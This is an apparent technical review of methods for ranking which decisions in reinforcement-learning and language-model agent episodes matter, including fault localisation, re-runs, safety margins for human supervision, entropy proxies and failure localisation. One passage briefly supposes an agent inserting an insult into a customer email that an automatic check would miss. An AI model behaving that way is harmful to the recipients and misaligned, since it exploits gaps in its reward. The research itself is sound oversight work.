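Exactly the same screen rarely appears twice in Atari games, so Pouget and colleagues group similar screens to get enough repeats to count. They crop each screen, convert it to greyscale, shrink it to 18 by 14 pixels and reduce the brightness to a few levels. Screens that look the same afterwards count as one state. In CartPole, they round the measurements of the cart and pole and ignore the difference between left and right. Each score therefore applies to a group of situations, and a marked state can trigger the default action for several frames in a row if the simplified picture stays the same.

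The pass condition also affects what the ranking measures. Pouget and colleagues wanted a balance of passes and failures, so they lowered the required reward when too many episodes failed. In their 2021 settings, the threshold is 0 for 14 of 23 Atari games, including Breakout. A Breakout score can't be negative, so every episode would pass if the condition were a reward of at least 0, as the settings state. Elsewhere they describe the condition as earning more than the threshold. A single point would then be enough, though their policy averages 19.6. A ranking made this way finds the states that matter for scoring at all, and it can miss those that matter only for scoring more, as they acknowledge. In the 2020 version, the Breakout threshold was 19 for a policy that averaged 23.1.

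### Is fault localisation non-causal?

Suppose 100 episodes reach a certain state. The agent follows the policy there in 80 of them and takes the default action in the other 20.

| Action in this state | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | $a_{ep} = 72$ | $a_{ef} = 8$ | 0.9 |
| The default | $a_{np} = 4$ | $a_{nf} = 16$ | 0.2 |

The difference in pass rates is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. If a pass counts as a return of 1 and a failure as 0, this is an estimate of a decision effect, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.51 to 0.89.

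McNamee and Chockler call fault localisation a "non-causal" ranking procedure, unlike their own. The label fits software, because whether a test runs a line depends on the test's input and on what the program did earlier. For example, a line that prints an error message runs mostly in failing tests, so it looks suspicious even though it didn't cause the failures.

The policy version, like the re-run procedure, decides at random whether to replace the policy's action with the default action. It decides when the agent first reaches a state, so episodes with and without the replacement differ systematically only in the action and its consequences. Leaving out episodes that never reached the state doesn't bias the comparison, because the agent arrives before the random choice is made. Counting them as "not replaced" would bias it, because the default action would then appear to cause the failures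 in a state that the agent enters only when things are already going badly.

In September 2021, causaLens, the company where McNamee and Chockler worked, announced the paper by Pouget and colleagues as a method based on "causality-enabled fault localization". That description is closer to the truth, though only the random replacement is causal. The formulas were designed for data without such replacement.

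The difference in pass rates is still not quite the effect that McNamee and Chockler define, because other states also switch to the default. It measures a decision's effect for a policy that often uses the default elsewhere. On the ledge with ten fatal alternatives, this made the early decisions look less important than the late ones. With the two levers that open a gate, this helps. Suppose either lever is enough and the replacement rate is 0.2. The agent always gets through if it pulls the first lever, but only 80% of the time if it walks past, because it sometimes walks past the second lever too. Each lever then has an effect of 0.2 instead of 0, so the levers no longer rank as irrelevant. If the gate needs both levers, each has an effect of 0.8.

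### Pass and fail the wrong way round

The published formulas don't match the paper's definitions of the counts. In software, a line gets a high score if running it is associated with failure. Pouget and colleagues let $e$ stand for following the policy, keep $f$ for failure and leave the formulas unchanged. A state therefore gets a high score if following the policy there is associated with failure, which is the opposite of what they want to find.

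There are two natural ways to correct this. Swapping pass and fail gives high scores to policy actions associated with success, while swapping the two actions gives high scores to default actions associated with failure. The table compares these corrections for three states, each with 80 episodes under the policy's action and 20 under the default. The first state is the one from the earlier example.

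| State | Pass rate, policy | Pass rate, default | Effect | Ochiai as printed | Pass and fail swapped | Actions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

As printed, Ochiai ranks the most important state last. Tarantula does worse, ranking the three states in reverse order of importance, with scores of 0.26, 0.42 and 0.50.

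Pouget and colleagues almost certainly did not compute the scores with the formula as printed. On their map of Tarantula scores for MiniGrid, turns score higher than steps straight ahead. The printed formula would reverse this, because walking straight matches the default of repeating the previous action and so should score about 0.5, while the more important turns would score below that. They also report that Tarantula was one of the best scores in CartPole, which would be very odd if its ranking were reversed.

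The mismatch goes back at least to Sun and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the policy paper. They hide random pixels of an image and count the test as passed if the classifier still gives the same label. Under their definitions, a pixel scores high if it is visible when the label changes. They admit to "slightly abusing the notions of passing and failing tests". Their software adds pixels in ranked order until the classifier recognises the image again, and it reached 76.7% accuracy on a benchmark with known answers. A reversed ranking would be unlikely to reach that accuracy, so their code probably ranked pixels in the intended order too.

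The two corrections can give different rankings, so it still matters which one the code makes. With pass and fail swapped, Ochiai ranks Z, where the decision has no effect, above Y, where it has an effect of 0.4. The score rises with the pass rate under the policy's own action, so states from which the agent usually succeeds anyway tend to score higher. Swapping the actions puts the three states in the right order, but then states from which the agent usually fails tend to score higher. For example, a state with a pass rate of 10% under either action would score 0.42, more than the 0.39 for a state where the default lowers the pass rate from 100% to 85%.

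Wong-II has a more basic problem, because it leaves out what happened after the default action and so can't measure the difference the decision made. With pass and fail swapped, its formula is $a_{ep} - a_{ef}$, which is 64 for both X and Z. The score also grows with the number of episodes that reach a state, so it partly ranks states by how common they are.

All these scores use the same four counts as the difference in pass rates. An analyst can compute that difference directly from the counts, and its meaning and sign are obvious. Better still, the analyst can record each episode's return and compare average returns, which makes a pass condition unnecessary.

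### The pruning test

Pouget and colleagues check a ranking by building pruned policies from it. They start with the default action in every state, then restore the policy's own actions in ranked order, highest first. At each stage, they run the pruned policy for 100 episodes in MiniGrid or CartPole, or 50 in an Atari game, and average the reward. If the ranking is good, restoring the policy's actions in a few states should recover the original performance.

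For Atari games, a random policy's score counts as 0% and the original policy's score as 100%. In Pong, a random policy averages −13.1 and the original policy 6.7, so recovering 90% means scoring about 4.7.

The table gives the smallest shares at which a pruned policy recovered 90% when its default was to repeat the previous action. The "share of steps" is the proportion of steps during play on which the pruned policy used the original policy's action.

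| Environment | Share of states, fault localisation | Share of states, random ranking | Share of steps, fault localisation | Share of steps, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| DemonAttack | 20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
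| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Fault localisation easily beats a random ranking in all of these environments when measured by share of states, but the results are much less impressive when measured by share of steps. In DemonAttack, the pruned policy uses the default in 80% of states but still follows the original policy in 98% of its steps, so it is hardly simpler to watch or explain. Pruned policies recovered 90% of the original performance in 17 of the 23 Atari games, and in 13 of those 17 the original policy still chose at least 84% of the actions. The exceptions were Breakout, James Bond, Krull and Pong.

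One likely reason for the gap is that the list of states includes many that the original policy rarely or never visits. The agent reaches them during the ranking because earlier replacements lead it there. Suppose a deterministic policy passes through 20 states on its way to the goal, and the replacements lead the agent into another 80. Restoring the first 20 recovers the full reward with 20% of the states, but the pruned policy then behaves exactly like the original. The ranking would have found the policy's usual route without showing that any step along it could be left out.

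For the same reason, ranking states by how often the agent visits them does well when measured by the share of states restored. It does badly when measured by the share of steps, because restoring the most common states first brings back most of the policy's behaviour. Pouget and colleagues report both figures, so readers can see this difference. The strongest evidence that a policy can do without many of its decisions comes from the environments where both figures are low, such as CartPole and Pong.

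Six games never reached 90% of the original performance: Alien, BankHeist, Boxing, ChopperCommand, RoadRunner and Yars' Revenge. All of these except Alien and Boxing recovered half of it.

Grouping screens better can help. Pouget and colleagues also tried a version for Breakout that keeps only the rounded positions of the ball and paddle. The pruned policy then needed 40% of the states instead of 10%, but followed the original policy in 41% of steps instead of 54%. The two shares of states are hard to compare because the versions divide the game into different states.

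In CartPole, Pouget and colleagues compared the trained policy, which always kept the pole up for 200 steps, with one they had stopped training early, which averaged 97. The two policies chose the same action in about 64% of states overall, but in 80% of the states in the top tenth of the Tarantula ranking. They agreed less often than they did overall in the tenth of states that the agent visited most. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a policy learns to act well in the most important states first. This fits the data, but the right action may also just be more obvious when the pole is about to fall.

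### Problems with the test

The pruning test replaces many decisions at once, while a decision effect describes one replacement in an otherwise unchanged policy. A ranking can therefore be right about single effects and still do badly on the test. For example, if pulling either of two levers is enough to get the reward, replacing one pull has no effect, so both pulls rank at the bottom. The pruned policy then replaces both and gets no reward. Fault localisation has an advantage on this test because its scores also come from episodes with many replacements. The test suits someone who wants a pruned policy, but it is an indirect check on a ranking of single effects.

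Pouget and colleagues also made a fault localisation ranking with each of the four formulas and reported the best result at each point, whereas the random ranking had only one result. If the rewards of single episodes have a standard deviation equal to half the original policy's average, an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the four rankings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of the four results would then be about 7 points too high on average. Pouget and colleagues argue that a user can pick whichever formula works best, which is fair if the user then tests the chosen policy on new episodes.

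The published curves plot the best performance so far, so they never fall, even though the measured performance sometimes does. Restoring a state can send the agent along a new route where other states still have the default action, and it may fail there. If restoring 30% of the states recovers 70% of the reward and restoring 35% recovers only 60%, the curve shows 70% at both points. This is the right way to report the best policy available for a given number of states, but it hides the cases where restoring a supposedly important decision did harm, and it carries any lucky result through the rest of the curve.

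These two choices make the results look somewhat better than they are, but they can't explain gaps as large as 49% against 99% in MiniGrid. They matter more when two serious rankings have similar results.

The test can also make a ranking look worse than it is, because the pruned policy takes the default action in any state not seen during the ranking. In Boxing, about 75% of the states the agent visited during the test were new, and the pruned policy recovered only 30% of the original performance. This failure is weak evidence against the order of the ranked states. Pouget and colleagues suggest ranking for longer, grouping states more coarsely or letting the original policy act in new states. The last option would make the test a fairer measure of the ranking, but the pruned policy would then take the default action even less often.

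### The head-to-head comparison

McNamee and Chockler used the pruning test to compare their causal ranking with fault localisation in twenty MiniGrid worlds with lava. Both rankings recovered the original reward about equally quickly. McNamee and Chockler acknowledge the "lack of an overall performance improvement" but argue that a causal effect is more direct and easier to interpret.

The argument about interpretation is good. An effect of 0.7 means that the default action lowers the pass rate by 70 percentage points, while an Ochiai score of 0.92 has no such meaning. But the experiment doesn't show that a good ranking can be made without causal information, because both methods used it. McNamee and Chockler say they followed a similar procedure for both and replaced the fault localisation scores with the causal effect. If they computed both measures from the same randomised episodes, they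 compared two ways of summarising the same data.

Lava worlds are also an easy case. A random action next to lava can end the episode immediately, while in an open area it usually delays the agent by only a step or two. Any reasonable score should rank the dangerous states highly, so a tie there doesn't show that the methods would also give similar rankings for decisions with small or delayed effects.

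McNamee and Chockler also report that performance rose steadily towards that of the original policy as they restored more decisions. This would be good evidence for the ranking if the raw results rose steadily too. But they don't say whether they drew their curves in the same way as Pouget and colleagues, using a method that prevents the curves from falling whatever the ranking.

Both papers use pruning because an exact ranking is intractable for all but very simple policies. In a small grid world, however, single effects take little compute to calculate. The MiniGrid policy that Pouget and colleagues tested earns 0.88 on average, which corresponds to about 43 steps per episode. MiniGrid has seven actions, so each step has six alternatives. If the policy is deterministic and the layout stays fixed, about 260 continuations give the exact effect of every alternative in one episode. An analyst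 could then check how closely each ranking matches the true order of effects without building a pruned policy, but neither paper reports such a check.

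## Can a cheaper signal replace the re-runs?

A person supervising a fleet of drones or self-driving trucks needs to know right away whether the next decision is one to watch, and can't wait for thousands of simulated episodes. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that can replace re-runs.

The signals that need the least computation are numbers the policy's network already produces, such as estimated action values or action probabilities. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) and *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) train a second model to find the important steps. *EDGE* fits its model to recorded episodes, while *StateMask* trains its model in the simulator. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates importance from a mathematical model of the environment.

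| Method | What it needs from the policy | What it needs from the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between action values | Its learned action values | Nothing |
| Probability gap or entropy | Its action probabilities | Nothing |
| EDGE | Recorded actions | Recorded states and rewards |
| StateMask | Its action in any given state | A simulator for training |
| Importance-driven testing | Its action in any given state | All transition probabilities |
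| Re-runs | Its action in any given state | A simulator that can restore past states |

Action values and probabilities come from inside the policy, so signals based on them don't work on a black box. The other methods do.

### Gaps and entropy

If a policy's learned action values were exact, the gap between the highest and the lowest would be the loss from replacing the best action with the worst. In the lava example, the gaps would be 0 at the doors, 0.9 at the bridge and 0.2 on the far bank. Re-runs rank these decisions in the same order. But learned values are estimates that can be inaccurate for actions the policy rarely tries.

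Action probabilities are harder to interpret, because they measure how strongly the policy prefers an action, not how much the action affects the return. The table compares three decisions, each between two actions. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the return when the policy draws its action again.

| Decision | Values of the two actions | Probability of the first | Loss from a random replacement | Spread | Probability gap | Entropy (bits) |
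|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital and certain | 1 and 0 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.998 | 0.01 |
| Harmless habit | 1 and 1 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.01 |
| Close call | 1 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. With two actions, it is highest when the probability gap is zero and falls as the gap grows, so the two signals rank decisions in opposite orders. People use both as signs of importance, but they suit different replacement actions. A large gap can point to decisions where a random action would do harm, while high entropy can point to decisions the policy might easily have made differently. Neither signal can distinguish a decision that is vital to the reward from a habit that has little effect on it.

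### A test in two Atari games

Grushin and colleagues checked the gap against re-runs. They call the quantity they want to predict "true criticality", the expected loss from $n$ random actions in a row:

$$c(t,n) = E_{\pi}[R] - E_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

Here $R$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, and $\pi'(t,n)$ takes uniformly random actions for $n$ steps and then follows $\pi$ again. For a deterministic policy and $n=1$, this is the decision effect with a uniform random replacement.

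They estimate it by restoring the state and re-running, as in the earlier procedure. If the states of a deterministic environment can't be restored, the analyst can replay the recorded actions from the start. The method doesn't work if the environment is random and its states can't be restored.

They tested two agents in each of two games, Pong and Beamrider, a game in which the player's ship shoots at enemy ships. One agent was trained with A3C, which produces policies that output action probabilities, and its signal was the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability. The other was trained with APE-X, which learns action values, and its signal was the gap between the highest and lowest value. Both signals adapt a measure that other researchers proposed in 2017 for choosing when to attack a policy.

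For each agent and game, they sampled 1,000 moments and estimated the loss from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They chose half the moments at random and the other half to cover the whole range of the signal, since the gap is small at most steps. Earlier tests covered only moments with a high signal, so they couldn't detect important decisions where the signal was low.

The relationship between the gap and true criticality was noisy. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action rarely did much harm unless the gap was above 5, and many moments with the largest gaps still had a true criticality near zero. After 16 random actions, even moments with a gap of 1 showed a noticeable loss.

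In Pong, importance didn't even rise consistently with the gap. With four random actions, the A3C agent's gap understated the importance of moments where the gap was between 4 and 8. This agent won nearly every point, so a policy can play almost perfectly even when its probabilities are a poor guide to which moments matter.

### Safety margins

Grushin and colleagues turn the noisy signal into a cautious warning. A safety margin is the number of random actions that the agent can probably afford before the expected loss exceeds a limit $\zeta$ chosen by the user. For each signal value $p$ and each tested number of actions $n$, they find the 95th percentile of true criticality, $b(p,n)$, among moments with similar signals. The margin is

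$$s(p,\zeta) = \max\{n : b(p,n') \le \zeta \text{ for every tested } n' \le n\}$$

Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the 95th percentile at the current signal value is 0.2 for one random action, 0.4 for two and 0.9 for four. The margin is then 2. Building the table takes many re-runs, but afterwards a monitor only has to look up the current signal value in it.

The percentiles were fairly accurate on 200 moments not used to calculate them. True criticality should have exceeded the limit in 5% of cases, and it did so in 0% to 7%, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. A signal that often misses dangerous moments leads to excessive caution, because the 95th percentile is then high almost everywhere and even safe moments get small margins. The table leaves out the highest signal values because there were too few data for them.

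The best-known result is that the lowest 5% of safety margins contain 47% of the A3C agent's losses in Beamrider. In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), this 47% is the share of cases in which the gap just before the agent's ship was destroyed was among the top 5% of all gaps, compared with 5% expected by chance. For the APE-X agent, the share was only 22%.

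They suggest that a person who supervised just 5% of decisions might prevent almost half of the losses. The person would need to know a better action and have time to take it. With a limit of 0.5, the APE-X agent's margin averaged 0.97 over the whole game. It was still 0.99 four steps before destruction, which gave no warning, and had fallen to 0 one step before. The A3C agent's margin four steps before destruction was 0.82, already well below its average of 3.09, but four steps of an Atari game last a fraction of a second.

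The 47% also isn't evidence that the gap predicts how much a decision affects reward. Just before the ship is destroyed, true criticality is low because the policy's own actions are leading to the loss and random ones can hardly do worse. A ranking based on re-runs would put these decisions near the bottom. Grushin and colleagues explain that the gap is still large because the network has learned from similar situations in which the choice did matter. The gap is therefore useful for spotting danger, including danger the policy handles badly, but spotting danger is a different task from ranking the policy's decisions by their effect on reward.

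### Entropy in a search agent

*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested entropy on a language-model agent that answers questions by searching the web and reading pages. The paper defines a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the model draws its action again. After that action, the model always picks the most likely next word, so the redrawn action is the main source of variation.

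In more than half of the 294 states measured, which came from 70 tasks, redrawing the action had almost no influence on the outcome. In about 10%, the standard deviation was above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the agent succeeded with between 20% and 80% of the redrawn actions in those states. States before a search or a page visit tended to matter more than states before the agent read a text or gave its answer, and the first few states mattered more than later ones. An analyst can see an action's type and position without access to the model.

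An action here is a whole piece of text, so nobody can list all the alternatives. Shen and colleagues estimate the entropy by sampling $N$ actions $Y_i$ and averaging how improbable each was per token, where a token is a word or part of a word:

$$H(s) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|Y_i|}\log \pi(Y_i \mid s)$$

This requires the model's token probabilities, but no continuations.

Influential states had higher entropy, with a p-value of 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. As a measure of the link's strength, Shen and colleagues report a Cliff's delta of 0.42, which is the probability that an influential state has higher entropy than an uninfluential one, minus the probability of the reverse. If there are no ties, the influential state has the higher entropy in 71% of pairs made up of one state of each kind, compared with 50% for guessing.

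That is too weak for a reliable ranking. Suppose 10% of states are influential and entropy follows a bell curve of the same width in influential and non-influential states. An analyst who flagged the 10% of states with the highest entropy would then find only a little over a quarter of the influential ones.

Part of the link also follows from the definition, since redrawing an action that the model almost always takes rarely changes the outcome. The link could be weaker if the replacement action were random or corrected instead.

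Shen and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is less useful when the model is confidently wrong. In their example, an agent had to name the spouse of the singer Rosanne Cash. It read that Cash had married Rodney Crowell in 1979 and answered "Rodney Crowell" without another search. A second agent searched once more and found that Cash had later married John Leventhal. If the first agent was sure of its answer, entropy would have been low at the step where a different action would have fixed the result.

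Entropy did help in training. CARL uses it to choose which states to run extra continuations from, then learns from the measured rewards. Choosing those states at random instead lowered the average answer score from 58.4 to 56.2. In ALFWorld, Zhang's test was too small to show whether choosing steps by low confidence beat choosing them at random.

### Models that learn which steps matter

EDGE predicts an episode's final reward from its states and actions. A recurrent neural network first summarises each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then turns each summary into a number, using similarities between steps and between whole episodes. A linear formula adds up these numbers with a weight for each step, and the weights are the importance scores. In the main version, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 57 has the same score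 in all of them. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues take the highest-scoring steps and add the steps that correlate strongly with them.

EDGE never changes an action, so the steps it finds predict the result but may not affect it. In a lost game of Pong, it highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Those steps predict the loss very well, but if the paddle was already too far away, no action could have prevented the loss, and re-runs would give these decisions an effect of zero.

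Guo and colleagues do use re-runs to test the scores:

1. Take the highest-scoring steps of an episode and find the longest unbroken stretch among them.
2. Replay the episode up to that stretch.
3. Take random actions for the length of the stretch, then let the policy finish.
4. Compare the change in reward with the length of the stretch.

In the version that Cheng and colleagues use, where higher is better, the fidelity score is

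$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{T}$$

where $d$ is the change in reward, $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, $l$ the length of the stretch and $T$ the length of the episode. A stretch covering 10% of the episode that changes the reward by half the maximum gets the same score as a stretch covering 1% that changes it by a twentieth. The test ignores high-scoring steps outside the longest stretch, even if one of them is the most important of all. It also never checks the low-scoring steps. EDGE did better on this test than four kinds of alternative in all three of the main games, but this doesn't show that its full ranking is right.

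StateMask comes closer to an intervention. A second network, the mask, takes each state as input and determines whether to keep the policy's action or replace it with a different random one. Training encourages the mask to randomise many actions while keeping the total reward close to the original. A state's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the policy's action there. *RICE* (2024) later simplified the training by using plain PPO and adding a reward bonus for each action the mask randomises.

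Training the mask took from 800 steps for CartPole to 80 million for the strategy game StarCraft II, so for a single episode it may take more computation than re-runs. It is worthwhile when the analyst wants scores for many episodes of the same policy.

Across ten games, the masked policy's average reward differed from the original policy's by 5% on average and 15% at most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in five of the games the published settings give zero weight to the incentive to randomise, so a mask that kept every action would preserve the reward perfectly. The fidelity test is more informative, and StateMask scored highest on it in every game.

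Cheng and colleagues also used each method to pick 10% of the steps, forced random actions at those steps, and measured how far the policy's win rate fell. "Lazy gap" is the highest action value minus the average action value.

| Game | State value | Lazy gap | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.4 points | 36.2 | 63.0 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 14.8 | 28.9 | 2.6 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
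| DouDizhu | 18.6 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 77.3 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask did the most damage in every game, though in Connect 4 its lead over EDGE was within the variation between runs. The lazy gap needs no extra training if the policy already has action values, and it did at least 80% as much damage as StateMask in three of the five games, but less than half as much in Pong. EDGE did well in Pong but did almost no damage in the card game DouDizhu, so a good result in one game is weak evidence of a good result in another.

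StateMask can misjudge the importance of decisions in two cases. If randomising a good decision loses as much reward as randomising a bad one gains, the total stays the same and the mask may mark both as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this. The other case arises when one decision can substitute for another. If either of two levers opens a gate, the mask can preserve the reward by keeping one pull and randomising the other, so one lever looks important and the other unimportant, although they are interchangeable.

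### Calculating importance without sampling

Pranger and colleagues avoid sampling error by using the environment's transition probabilities. Their method, importance-driven testing, checks whether a deterministic policy is safe, such as whether it stays out of lava with a required probability.

1. For every state, calculate the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve.
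2. Rank each state by how much the choice of action there can change the highest achievable probability.
3. Ask the policy what it does in the top-ranked states, and delete the other actions in those states from the model.
4. Recalculate both probabilities. If even the lowest one meets the requirement, the state is proven safe. If even the highest one falls short, the state is unsafe.
5. Repeat until the two probabilities nearly agree everywhere.

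In the lava example, with reaching the goal as the requirement, the first round would give the doors a rank value of 0, the bridge 0.9 and the choice of path 0.2, assuming the best possible later decisions. If the policy took the detour, the value at the bridge would fall to 0.7 in the next round. The ranking therefore initially depends only on the environment and reflects the policy only as testing reveals its decisions. It shows where a bad choice could do the most harm, even if the policy chooses well there.

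The proof can cover states in which nobody has queried the policy, because the lowest probability assumes the worst choice there. In a grid world with 196 states, 33 queries were enough to classify 145 states as safe and 51 as unsafe. Querying in random order took almost 196. For a drone flying between buildings, with 25,517 states, the ranking cut the time from about 30 minutes to under 5 at the lowest wind setting. At the highest setting, the method found 775 states where the policy was unsafe although a safe choice existed.

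The guarantee applies to the model, so it may not hold in the real environment if the model's transition probabilities are wrong. For an agent that searches the open web, nobody can write those probabilities down. Large environments also force compromises. For the Atari game Skiing, which has about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the method can miss unsafe behaviour in the untested states because it counts a whole group as safe if all its tested states pass.

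### When a proxy is enough

A live monitor has to use a proxy because it can't run the future many times before each action. Occasional false alarms are acceptable there, and safety margins give some protection against a noisy signal. A proxy is also good enough for choosing which decisions to test with re-runs. In a 100-step episode with 50 re-runs per arm, testing only the ten decisions with the strongest signal takes 1,000 continuations instead of 10,000. The re-runs then give the effects and ranking of those ten decisions.

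A proxy can't measure a decision's causal effect on reward, and a low proxy value is poor evidence that the decision was harmless. This matters most when someone wants to leave a decision unsupervised or rule it out as the cause of a failure.

The analyst also has to recheck the proxy for each policy. In one game, 22% of one agent's losses occurred at the highest signal values, compared with 47% for another agent. The same kind of signal also behaved differently in Pong and Beamrider. Further training can change a network's probabilities without changing which decisions matter.

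The check should include randomly chosen decisions with a low signal. Suppose an analyst uses re-runs to measure the effects of 100 such decisions accurately and finds no large effect. With 95% confidence, at most about 3% of the low-signal decisions have a large effect, because a higher share would probably have shown up in the sample. In an episode with 900 low-signal decisions, up to about 27 could still have a large effect.

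## What does a decision's rank not tell you?

A ranking of decisions can mislead even when an analyst knows every action value in the episode exactly, so that neither sampling noise nor a poor proxy affects it. The ranking gives each decision a single number, which mixes how much was at stake with how well the policy chose.

### Stakes and quality

The table shows four decisions with three actions each. The effect is computed by replacing the chosen action with one drawn uniformly at random from all three, including the chosen action itself. The spread is the highest action value minus the lowest, and the shortfall is the highest value minus the value of the chosen action.

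| Decision | Chosen action | Other actions | Effect | Absolute effect | Spread | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good save | 0.9 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Grave mistake | 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.9 | −0.47 | 0.47 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Middling choice | 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Idle choice | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting by effect puts the grave mistake at the bottom, like the detour in the lava example. Sorting by absolute effect moves it up to tie with the good save, but the list doesn't show which of the two was the mistake. The middling choice looks irrelevant in both orders because its better and worse alternatives cancel out.

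The spread ranks the middling choice first because more depended on it than on any other. But the spread doesn't depend on which action the policy took, so it would be the same if the policy had taken the action worth 0.1. The shortfall identifies both mistakes and is zero for the good save. An analyst who can test every action separately should therefore report the spread to show how much was at stake and the shortfall to show how good the choice was. The action that appears best needs fresh re-runs, as does the top of a ranking.

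A policy's highest-stakes decisions are also a poor guide to how good it is overall. *I Don't Think So*, a 2021 paper on comparing agents, points out that the states that matter most to one agent probably matter most to another too. If both act alike in those states, a summary of them can make the agents look similar even when their abilities differ greatly. For example, the strong and weak CartPole policies from the section on fault localisation mostly agreed in the top-ranked states.

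For agents that write text, nobody can list every action and find the best. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, instead compare each step with the agent's own average behaviour. They continue a failed coding run many times from different points and estimate the chance of success $V(h_t)$ after the first $t$ steps. The drop at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

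In a deterministic environment, this score is the advantage with its sign reversed. It measures mistakes, so a step where the agent reliably avoided disaster gets no credit.

Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. The models marked a step in 162 of their 188 answers and said "no mistake" in the other 26. The chance of success didn't drop at about two thirds of the marked steps, and only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at five of the ten marked steps that the researchers tested.

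This is good evidence that a step can look wrong to a reader without lowering the agent's chances, but the exact figures are uncertain. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, the standard error of a drop can reach 0.18. Both ends of the largest drop had at least 32 continuations in only 13 of the 47 runs. Like the advantage, the drop does not reflect mistakes that the agent always makes.

### Reasons and rewards

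Two driving policies that steer identically in every test get the same ranking, even if one follows the road markings and the other follows the shadow of a barrier. The difference matters on a cloudy day, when the barrier casts no clear shadow, but a ranking based on actions and returns in those tests can't show which cue each policy follows.

A decision's rank doesn't tell you whether the policy has learned the right values. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) define a critical state as one where the best action has a much higher learned value than the average action. They imagine a self-driving car whose critical states include an empty crosswalk but not a pedestrian crossing elsewhere. Re-running the drive with different decisions would show that stopping for the pedestrian affects reward and stopping at the empty crosswalk doesn't.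 Comparing this ranking with the list of critical states would show that the policy has learned the wrong values, which neither list shows alone.

The reward also determines which consequences count toward a decision's rank. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes four Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One earned reward for staying alive, and another lost reward for every step it survived. Walking into a ghost would rank near the bottom for the first agent and near the top for the second. Both rankings would be correct, but a person who assumed the wrong reward would misread them.

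Most omissions from a reward are less obvious. In Canale and Soulis's simulated back office, an automatic check compares refunds, cancellations, stock and required emails with the expected result. It covers only the mandatory content of an email, so an agent's decision to add an insult would have zero effect on the reward. An analyst who cares about something the reward omits can record it during the same continuations and make a second ranking. For a car, Pouget and colleagues suggest a ranking that counts only crashes.

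### Rare disasters

Averaging can hide a disaster even when the reward includes it. Suppose a car can overtake or wait behind a slow truck.

| | Overtake | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Return without a crash | 10 | 9.8 |
| Return with a crash | −90 | No crash possible |
| Probability of a crash | 0.001 | 0 |
| Expected return | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of returns | −90 | 9.8 |

Overtaking has an effect of $9.9 - 9.8 = 0.1$ compared with waiting, so it looks slightly better. But a policy that overtakes a thousand times has about a 63% chance of crashing at least once. The ranking is right to favour overtaking if a reward of −90 correctly expresses how bad a crash is, but if the designer picked that number without much thought, any error in it carries over to the ranking.

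Two other measures would draw the analyst's attention to the decision. One is the change in the probability of a crash, which is 0.001 here and zero for any decision that can't cause one. The other is the average of the worst returns (conditional value at risk), which overtaking lowers by 99.8.

Both measures need many re-runs. Fifty continuations with overtaking have only about a 5% chance of including a crash. If none crashes, the estimated effect is 0.2 and the decision looks safe. If one crashes, the estimate falls to −1.8. The analyst needs about 3,000 continuations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

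### Where to intervene

An engineer can't tell from a decision's rank whether changing it would help. The policy may already have taken the best action at a high-ranked decision, and a low-ranked decision may still have an effective repair. Suppose an agent has ten actions, and nine of them, including the one it chose, always fail, while the tenth succeeds 90% of the time. If the chosen action is compared with one picked uniformly at random from all ten, its effect is only −0.09, but switching to the tenth action would raise the success rate by 0.9.

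ReplayRCA has a language model correct one action of a failed run, then compares the outcome with re-runs that keep the original action. Canale and Soulis used 62 systematic failures, in which the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five continuations when it repeated its own action at an early checkpoint.

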